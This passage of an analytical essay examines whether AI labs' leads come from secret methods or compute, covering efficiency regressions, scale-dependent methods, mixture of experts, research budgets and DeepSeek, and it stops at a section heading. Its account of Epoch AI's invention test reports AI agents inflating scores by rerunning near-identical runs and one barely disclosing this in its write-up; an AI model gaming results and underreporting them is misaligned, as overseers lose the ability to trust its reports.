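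Microsoft's 60x may come partly from training data that resembles the test. Its best-known small models, the Phi series, learned from synthetic data, which is text written by other models. If Microsoft asks for clear explanations followed by exercises, the text will resemble exam questions more than ordinary web pages do. A model trained on it could then do better on MMLU-Pro than its general ability warrants. Microsoft would still have reached that score with little compute, but the multiplier would not carry over to other work. The 60x also leaves out the compute used by the models that wrote the data, as with Nvidia.

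The study can't settle whether this happened. It would help to see whether Microsoft's advantage shrinks on tests unlike an exam, but the researchers' only other test is MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. On that test, the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer widens from 41x to 186x. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. If developers can gain that much by targeting one subject, a developer effect on a single exam is poor evidence of general skill. Among the larger models, Microsoft falls to fourth, behind xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

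The study also leaves out research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about chips, time and rental prices, the final run of GPT-4.5 cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Much of the rest went into experiments, some of which presumably produced the methods that made the final run efficient. The regression attributes that efficiency to the lab's methods without counting the compute used to develop them. This biases the result in favour of secret methods, the opposite of the effect of overestimating GPT-4.5's compute.

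The study estimates each developer effect as a single constant over two and a half years, so it captures mainly lasting advantages. If a lab always had a new method that gave it a 2x advantage, and each method spread to everyone else within a year, the developer effect would include that continuing 2x. If the lab instead had a 10x advantage for six months and none otherwise, the study would attribute most of it to the model terms and, once the method had spread, to shared progress. The study has too few models per company to let the developer effects change over time.

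### Reasoning models and later estimates

The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because its data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. Including them doesn't change the breakdown of the overall variation. Scale then explains less of the progress at the frontier, but still more than any other factor.

This matters because o1 is the clearest known case of a closed lab having an important method before anyone else. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new kind of post-training lets a lab match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million. The essay calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies with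 the benchmark. Still, a 10x gain from one method is larger than the regression's 7.5x estimate for all shared progress over the whole period. OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 at programming and search with less training compute. The company's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

No later study seems to have estimated training efficiency for each lab with reasoning models included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, which works like a chess rating. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal. This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmarks in common. It also makes it harder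 for a developer to make a model look better by preparing it for a single benchmark.

To separate methods from compute, one study used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The study measured how capability rose with compute in these models and applied that slope to frontier models in general. It excluded distilled models because the teacher's compute would distort the count. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range is 1x to 50x, largely because the slopes for the three Llama generations are quite different.

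On the same scale, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have supplied about 0.3 of that with compute held constant. By this estimate, methods account for a little over half of progress at the frontier, whereas the study of 809 models gives them a negative share. If GPT-4.5 used as little compute as Epoch AI's benchmark-based figure suggests, everything other than compute supplied about 40 percent of the gain over Llama 2, and much of the disagreement disappears. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out the other. Both also concern progress over time, and Ho and colleagues do not say which lab had the better methods at any given date.

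*OckBench* (2025) compares how many tokens reasoning models from different labs produce to reach a given accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at its highest effort setting, scores 82.5 percent with 83,600 tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at medium effort, scores 82.0 percent with 3,200. This 26-fold difference could well reflect private post-training methods. But tokens from a small model cost much less than tokens from a large one, and a model at its highest setting may use most of its tokens to gain the last few points of accuracy. The numbers also change quickly. Anthropic cut the length of its Opus model's answers by three quarters from one version to the next, with almost no loss of accuracy.

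Mertens and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone could correct the compute figures and rerun the regression, though nobody appears to have done so. A corrected version would still use one slope for all developers and all sizes. They tested whether the slope changed between periods and found no significant difference, but they did not let it differ between developers. Ruan and colleagues allowed for such differences in their study of 77 open models from 21 families. Within each family, capability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but the starting level and the rate of increase could differ between families.

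The separate regressions on smaller and larger models suggest that a single slope is too simple. The slope is 1.10 among the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.47 among the larger half. Some of this difference may be spurious, because errors in the guessed compute of closed models would flatten the second slope. If the difference is real, a tenfold increase in compute raises the score less than half as much for larger models as for smaller ones, and the same improvement in score converts to a much larger compute multiplier. Shared progress would then be equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 50x for large models, instead of 7.5x.

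## Methods whose benefit grows with compute

Experiments suggest that the two most important training methods of the past decade helped developers with a lot of compute far more than those with little. Some of the apparent progress in methods therefore came from buying more chips.

The experiments were designed to explain a result from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That 2024 study used 231 models to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every seven or eight months. This comes to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023 (later work often dates the gain from 2012). The researchers called this a naive extrapolation. They saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that recent methods might do little for small models.

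In their equation, efficiency depended only on the date. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so a single method that became more useful with scale would have looked like a steady stream of new methods.

### Small changes add up to little

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tried to account for the 22,000x by rebuilding old and new models. They first ran ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

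Most components made little difference. A better way of keeping the signals inside the network at a stable size gave a 1.87x gain, and a better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44x gain. The modern optimiser, the rule for adjusting each parameter, gave a 1.67x gain over an older one. Different schedules for slowing the learning changed the result by less than 5 percent.

The changes also produced a smaller gain together than their separate estimates implied. Multiplying the estimates for four changes made since the original transformer of 2017 gives 3.55x, but the researchers measured a difference of only 1.33x when they reversed all four at once. When they included the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, the separate estimates multiplied to 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. The switch accounts for about 6x in both calculations, so nearly all of the shortfall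 comes from the four smaller changes. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Putting one old part into a new design therefore overstates how much the new part contributed.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better text gave a 12x gain and better recipes 3.7x, which would multiply to 44x, but the measured gain from both together was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years.

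This weakens the idea that a lab's lead consists of many small secrets. If Amodei's thirteen 1.2x gains overlapped as much as the four changes to the transformer, their combined gain would be about 1.7x instead of more than 10x. Overlap probably reduces the total by less than that, because a lab that tests each change on top of all its earlier ones has already accounted for it.

### Why a steeper slope matters

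The ablations left most of the 22,000x unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some changes were worth more at larger scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. For each design they fitted the curve

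error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and A sets the starting level. The 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The scaling exponent α gives the rate at which the rest of the error falls. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

That small difference in exponents has a large effect. To halve its avoidable error, a transformer needs 2^(1/0.093) times as much compute, or about 1,700 times, while an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067) times as much, or about 31,000 times. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 18. If the exponents were equal, that advantage would stay constant.

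In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9x at an avoidable error of 3.4 and 29x at 2.5. The advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), where C is the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in C raises it about 2.4-fold. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77x.

Without the four later changes to the transformer, by contrast, α was 0.089, which the researchers treat as no real change in slope. If the difference is real, the benefit of the four changes would nearly double over a millionfold increase in compute, but it would still only equal that of using two or three times as much compute.

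The other scale-dependent method is Chinchilla scaling, which corrected an earlier rule. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Given ten times the compute, a developer following that rule would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow about equally, by a little over three times. The earlier rule was nearly right for the small models from which Kaplan's team derived it. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule improves compute efficiency very little at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but by 3.4x at 10²² and about 7x at 10²³. The 2024 study calculated a gain of 2x to 4x for the frontier models of its time.

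The next table shows the estimated gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers' figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Multiplier | Share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88 percent. A developer who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20x from all these methods, less than the 32x that a decade of faster chips would have brought.

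### Weak points of the extrapolation

The totals have changed a lot between versions. The original version of November 2025 gave 21,400x, as quoted in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The 2026 ICML abstract gives 6,930x, about twice the current figure. The original total ran to the larger compute of 2025, which explains part of the first drop, but the ICML and current figures cover the same years, so this doesn't explain the difference between them. The share from the two big changes has hardly moved from the 91 percent that MIT FutureTech reported in its summary of the first version.

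The total is so unstable because it is extrapolated from small experiments. The LSTM runs stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the models in the table. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent would lower the total to 485x or raise it to 35,860x, even with the curves fixed to the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls the extrapolation heroic. He still thinks the experiments support the idea quite a bit that the benefit of methods depends on scale, and he now thinks much of the progress his study measured came from scaling up a few methods.

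The comparison also depends heavily on a single LSTM design. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer and found that two layers did worse at every size. But researchers have spent far more time learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers tend to gain more from long passages, so this may have understated their advantage.

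The 2024 study's own estimates for the transformer are much lower than 352x, at 8.4x for 10²² FLOP and 9.6x for 10²⁵ FLOP. But its equation lowers a transformer's error by a fixed percentage, so it can barely capture a steeper slope, and it compares transformers with a mixture of older designs. Experiments that vary only the design are better evidence about slopes, even at small scale. The size of the transformer's advantage at the frontier remains very uncertain.

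The 88 percent is also a share of only the gains the researchers counted. They did no experiments on training data and left data and tokenisers out of their total, which is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000x. If that whole shortfall came from methods that help equally at every scale, the two big changes would still account for 72 percent. The result is fairly robust for pretraining up to 2023, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

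It also does not show why one lab leads another, because Google published both the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, and all the leading labs now use transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured efficiency of the same series of models can grow 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers. To explain a private lead, we need to know whether newer methods also depend on scale.

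### Mixture of experts

The best-studied newer method is mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many small networks, or experts. Gundlach and colleagues counted its benefit as a constant 2x, based on others' results, but two larger studies found that the benefit grows with compute.

Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow and eventually disappears. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) traced this result to Clark's team training every model on 130 billion tokens, which is too little text for the larger ones. Krajewski's team ran more than 100 experiments, varying the amount of text and the size of the experts. Their fitted curves give an advantage of 20x over an ordinary model at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40x beyond 10²⁵,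 though the second figure is a very long extrapolation.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary ones grows with compute and with the proportion of experts left idle for each token. Their formula predicted an advantage of a little over 7x at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with slightly lower error and did slightly better on benchmarks, using about a seventh of the compute. But it had 17.5 billion parameters to store, almost three times as many as the ordinary model, and a count of operations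 doesn't include that extra memory.

The studies disagree about the size of the advantage, and the 7x estimate is more trustworthy because Tian's team checked it with a full training run. In both studies the advantage grows slowly. Krajewski's curves imply that it grows about 15 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, and Tian's formula implies about 25 percent, compared with 140 percent for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Whether the advantage grows at all may depend on the details. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, adding experts sometimes changes only the starting level of the curve, not its slope.

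### What the remaining progress consists of

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than Chinchilla scaling, have been worth less than 10x. He allows 2x or 3x for mixture of experts, under 1.5x for the small changes in Gundlach's ablations and another 2x for tricks that the ablations missed. He puts the rest of the progress in four other groups:

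- Techniques that let models handle long documents, which he considers very important but cannot put a number on.
- Tuning for particular hardware, which has a ceiling because no chip can exceed its full speed.
- Better data, including text from paid experts and text written by stronger models.
- New abilities, such as following instructions, reasoning at length and understanding images, which are not really gains in efficiency.

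Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for 6x, better learning algorithms for 5x, tuning for 2.5x and better data for 8x. These are guesses, chosen so that they multiply to 600, but two of them are fairly close to the results of an experiment Patel and Han published seven months later, which found 3.7x for model recipes and 12x for data.

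His limit of 10x probably holds for small models but not at the frontier. If mixture of experts is worth 7x at 10²² FLOP, the same calculation gives about 20x. The benefit of better data may instead shrink with scale. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, a private filtering method might be worth more to a small developer than to the lab that invented it. Patel and Han acknowledge that their runs were too small to settle how either kind of gain changes with scale.

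### Reinforcement learning

Nobody has published a multiplier for reinforcement learning as a function of compute, comparable to the curves for pretraining. The best evidence that it depends on scale comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who describe a model's success rate R with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

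R₀ is the success rate before this stage of training, C is the compute spent on the stage, and A is the ceiling that the method's success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how sharply the success rate rises. Some choices of method change how quickly the model improves, and others change the ceiling.

A method with a higher ceiling can be slower at first. Suppose one method has a ceiling of 60 percent and gets halfway there with one unit of compute, while another has a ceiling of 70 percent and needs four units to get halfway. If both start from zero and B is 1, the first method is ahead until about 17 units, so a lab with only ten units would be right to prefer it. After that, the second method is ahead. Once the second method passes 60 percent, its compute multiplier is infinite, because no amount of compute would let the first one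 match it.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only far beyond what most compute-constrained training reaches, so most developers may never get near it. Below the plateau, a simple rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score fits about as well as a curve that levels off. Both curves reliably predicted results in mathematics up to twice the compute of the experiments, but their predictions for coding and planning were noisier. That range is very short compared with the extrapolations in pretraining, so these curves can't show how today's methods would compare at a hundred times the compute.

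Reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from, because training can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* derives a scaling law for how the amount of pretraining changes the later learning curve. Forethought says that small models level off at much lower performance than large ones, but calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

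### What a secret is worth without the chips

The more steeply a method's benefit grows with compute, the less a stolen copy is worth to a rival with few chips. The next table shows what a secret worth 4x to the leading lab would be worth to rivals with less compute, at the growth rates above.

| If the secret behaves like | Worth with a tenth of the leader's compute | Worth with a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
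| A small change to the transformer | about 4x | about 4x |
| Mixture of experts | 3.2x to 3.5x | 2.0x to 2.6x |
| The transformer compared with the LSTM | 1.6x | 0.3x |

A value below 1x means the rival would do better with the old method. Most secrets remain useful despite a tenfold gap in compute. Only something as far-reaching as a new architecture would lose most of its value, and a university laboratory would lose far more of the benefit than a well-funded company would.

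Scale-dependent methods also make chips more valuable, even when every lab knows the methods. Ten times the compute cuts an LSTM's avoidable error by 14 percent and a transformer's by 19 percent. When Google published the transformer, it therefore increased what every lab could gain by outspending the others. In such cases it makes little sense to credit a lead to methods or compute alone, because the method determines how much an extra chip improves the model.

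This may or may not describe the secrets that labs hold today. The training behind o1 probably needs a strong base model, yet other labs soon reproduced it, some with less compute. If the method depends on scale, those labs were already large enough to use it.

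## Whether new methods can be found without frontier compute

If chips help a lab discover methods as well as use them, a poorer rival will struggle to find the methods that would let it manage with fewer chips. The argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can tell whether a method is useful without testing it near the scale at which a frontier lab would use it.
2. Tests of that size take a great deal of research compute.
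3. The labs with the most compute therefore find more methods.

### What labs spend on experiments

Most research compute goes to something other than the final runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at three companies. OpenAI's total comes from leaked investor documents, while MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) disclosed theirs when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of most final runs with this formula:

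cost = C / (S × u × 3,600) × p

C is training compute in FLOP, S is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and p is the price of renting a chip for an hour.

The same formula gives the price of an experiment. At 25 percent of peak speed and $2 an hour, which is near the middle of their assumptions, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A test run of 10²⁴ FLOP then costs about $2.2 million, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP about $22 million. The table shows how many such runs each company could have bought with the money it did not spend on final runs.

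| Developer | R&D compute spending in a year | Share spent on final runs | Remainder | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion | 2,000 | 200 |
| Zhipu AI | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million | 84 | 8 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million | 49 | 5 |

These are upper limits, because the remainder also covers synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. For comparison, the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 was 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Zhipu AI or MiniMax could test dozens of ideas at less than a hundredth of that compute each, but only a handful at a tenth or a twentieth. So the second step of the argument holds for tests close to full size, but not for tests a few hundred times smaller.

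The leaders' budgets have since grown a lot. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Part of the $10 billion presumably went to serving customers.

If followers could learn from the leaders which ideas work, they should skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu AI doesn't, and excluding video models from the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent. Three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, both followers spend several times as much on other research as on final runs, so what they can learn from the leaders doesn't replace their own experiments.

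### How a small test predicts a large run

Labs measure a method's multiplier on small models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend, so they don't have to test every idea at full size. Forethought points out that one test would be enough if researchers knew the multiplier was constant, but a method whose multiplier changes with scale needs tests at many scales. Researchers usually don't know in advance which kind they have.

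Extending the trend magnifies small errors. With the transformer's scaling exponent of 0.093, measuring a model's avoidable error 1 percent too low raises the estimated multiplier by about 11 percent, because 1.01^(1/0.093) = 1.11. Suppose a lab measures a multiplier of 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.3x at 10²² FLOP, and each figure could be off by 10 percent. The trend points to 1.5x at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true value could be from just under 1x, which would make the method worthless, to 2.2x, which would make it one of the best of the year.

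If the trend and margin of error stayed the same, a further test at 10²⁴ FLOP would narrow the range to between 1.2x and 1.8x. The test would cost about $4.5 million because the lab has to train one model with each method. OpenAI could afford such tests routinely, but Zhipu AI could afford them only for its best candidates.

Detecting a very large gain doesn't require this precision. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already about sixfold in tiny experiments, far beyond any measurement error. Frontier compute is most useful for sorting through small gains, such as Amodei's 1.2x improvements.

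Small tests also fail when small models behave differently from large ones. Reinforcement learning, for example, can't reward correct answers that a small model never produces. It also follows several other training stages, so Forethought expects experiments that isolate the effect of scale to be hard to design.

Anthropic ran into a failure of this kind in 2026, when it set nine AI research agents, each with a different starting direction, to find ways of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability their methods closed. gentic.news' *Anthropic's Claude AARs Hit 0.97 PGR in Lab, Fail on Production Models* (2026) reports that they closed 97 percent of the gap on small Qwen models, but that the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement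 on Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Size may not be the reason, since the models were also trained differently. But a team with only the small models could not have discovered the problem.

Forethought adds that larger tests can make a good idea easier to recognise. A new method usually has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning. If the new method's advantage grows with compute, even a poorly tuned version will win at a large enough scale, so a lab with a lot of compute needs less judgement to spot it. The lab's edge is temporary, because other researchers eventually get enough compute to see the same thing.

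### Where the major methods came from

Rich labs seem to have had an advantage in finding new methods so far. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. It concedes that inventing them may not have required much compute, but still finds it suggestive that rich labs invented them first.

The concession is clearly right for the transformer. The larger model in Google's 2017 paper trained for three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the prices above, that compute now costs about $50. A university group could have afforded the run in 2017, although Google presumably also paid for many failed attempts.

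Chinchilla scaling is a better example of a discovery that needed large tests. The old and new scaling rules give similar results at 10²⁰ FLOP, so small experiments could hardly have exposed the error in the old rule. Google DeepMind found it by training more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters.

Reasoning models are harder to classify. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending assumes that the extra training took 1 to 30 percent as much compute as training the underlying model, GPT-4o, or 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would cost roughly $220,000 to $34 million. A well-funded start-up could easily have paid the lower figure, but the upper one would have been a serious commitment even for Zhipu AI.

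The rich labs also hire many of the best researchers, and that alone could explain their record. Epoch AI puts pay for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also says poorer labs might be more inventive, because a shortage of chips pushes them to try risky ideas that save compute, whereas a lab about to start a very expensive run has more to lose from an untested method. Epoch AI thinks the rich labs still have the advantage overall. That is plausible, but a list of three famous inventions can't show how much of their record is due to compute and how much to talent.

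### Methods found cheaply

Several methods that large developers now use began in small experiments. Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention in May 2022. When a transformer relates the tokens in a passage to one another, a chip can spend much of its time moving intermediate results in and out of slow memory. FlashAttention does this calculation in blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, and recalculates some values instead of storing them. The team tested it on models with at most a few hundred million parameters, using eight chips, and trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast. PyTorch, the most popular software for building such models, included it in March 2023.

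A small test was enough because FlashAttention computes the same result as the standard procedure. It doesn't change how the model learns, so the researchers only had to measure speed. It performs slightly more operations, so a compute multiplier counted in FLOP captures none of its benefit.

The Muon optimiser took a longer route from small models to large ones. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced it in late 2024 for the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed error as fast as possible. Muon evens out each update so that a few directions of change don't dominate the rest. At the start of the contest, training took 45 minutes on eight chips and cost about $12 per attempt. By 2026, 77 successive records had cut the time to 1.4 minutes, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*.

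Moonshot AI then took Muon to larger models. In February 2025 it reported that, with two corrections, Muon needed only about half the compute of the usual optimiser. Moonshot trained a model with about 3 billion active parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took roughly 10²³ FLOP and would cost about $230,000 at the prices above. When it used Muon for its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 later that year, it had to add another fix to stop some internal values from growing uncontrollably. The original idea cost very little to test, but adapting it to large models took a company with a substantial number of chips, though far fewer than OpenAI had.

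DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a procedure for reinforcement learning, in February 2024. The usual procedure trains a second model to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does without it by having the model write a group of answers to the same question and comparing each answer's reward r with the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely.

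DeepSeek first tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, where it raised the score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. This small experiment produced the procedure, but the useful but modest gain did not show how much it could do. In January 2025 the company used the same procedure on a model nearly a hundred times larger to produce R1, its well-known reasoning model. By then OpenAI had released o1, so DeepSeek knew that this kind of training could lead to much better reasoning.

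These cases refute the strict claim that useful methods come only from frontier-scale experiments. They don't show that poor groups find as many methods as rich ones, because the cases are well-known successes and closed labs rarely say what they found or use. Other searches using little compute have brought smaller gains. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to nanochat over two days and found about 20 that helped, for a combined improvement of 11 percent. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps, and the winning changes were again mostly to the optimiser.

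Outsiders also have to compare their ideas with public recipes. A method that gives a 1.2x gain over a public recipe may add nothing to a leading lab's private one if the lab already has a method that does the same job. Only the leading labs can check for this overlap.

### Epoch AI's invention test

An experiment with AI agents gives some idea of how hard it is to rediscover a method that others have already found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked each to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a method from early 2026 in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

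Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs, some of which scored higher by chance. If identical runs typically differ by one point, the best of ten will average about one and a half points above the mean, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A human team can make the same mistake, which is another reason to distrust small gains from tests that use little compute.

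Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So a written description of a good method was not enough for these models, and some stolen documents may not be enough either. The people who developed SDPO found the method and made it work without such a description.

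The test provides much less evidence on whether rediscovery needs large compute, because it covered only one target method and one budget, and the agents used part of that budget on worthless reruns. Running it again with ten times as many chip-hours would be more informative. Judgement looks like the more immediate obstacle. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly lists creativity and judgement as current limits and compute as a possible later one.

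People can sometimes rediscover a method quickly once they know it exists. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design, but within seven months built a system that scored 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's estimates, the team used about half as much training compute. Knowing that a solution existed and roughly what it looked like gave the team a great advantage over the agents in the SDPO test.

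### Using the best model before release

A leading lab can also use its newest model for months before anyone else. On 5 September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He also said productivity had risen enough to bring some plans forward by six months (both remarks quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). OpenAI planned to ship the results at its developer conference, so they were probably products rather than training methods. Sottiaux also has an interest in promoting Astra.

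OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's public prices. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown significantly, and OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

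Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the amount of agent work. People still choose the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If the pace of research grows with the square root of labour times the square root of compute, 4.1 times the labour with the same chips would only double the pace, even if a day of agent work were as useful as a day of human work. Jean-Stanislas Denain, interviewed by Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, thinks the rapid growth in agent use suggests that researchers find agents very useful, but he doesn't consider the published figures strong evidence that progress is about to become self-sustaining.

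Liberty asks whether a private lead grows faster than it spreads. A simple calculation helps. If a lab has sole use of a model for k months, and the model makes its research r times as fast, an otherwise equal rival that gets the same model on release will reach the next milestone later by

k × (1 − 1/r) months

Three months of sole use puts the lab one month ahead if it works at 1.5 times the pace, and about eight days ahead at 1.1 times. The gains could add up over several generations of models, but only if rivals recovered less than the lab gained in each generation by copying what it had learned.

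This advantage doesn't fit neatly under either secrets or scale. An unreleased model is private, but it is a product of the lab's earlier methods and compute, not a method that someone could write down and hand over. Using it widely also takes chips. AI-driven research took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A rival that received only the lab's documents, or only chips, would still have to train its own model. The advantage is probably best described as a head start, which mostly ends when the lab begins selling the model. Keeping the model private for longer would extend the head start, but the lab would forgo sales that help pay for the next model.

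## What DeepSeek's efficiency results showed

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, came close to the closed labs with much less training compute, and it published its methods and the chip-hours it used. Some think a small company could match the closed labs only because their secrets were few or easy to find. Others think DeepSeek's own inventions prove how much methods matter. Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 cost about what one should have expected, because training gets cheaper every year.

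### What the $6 million covers

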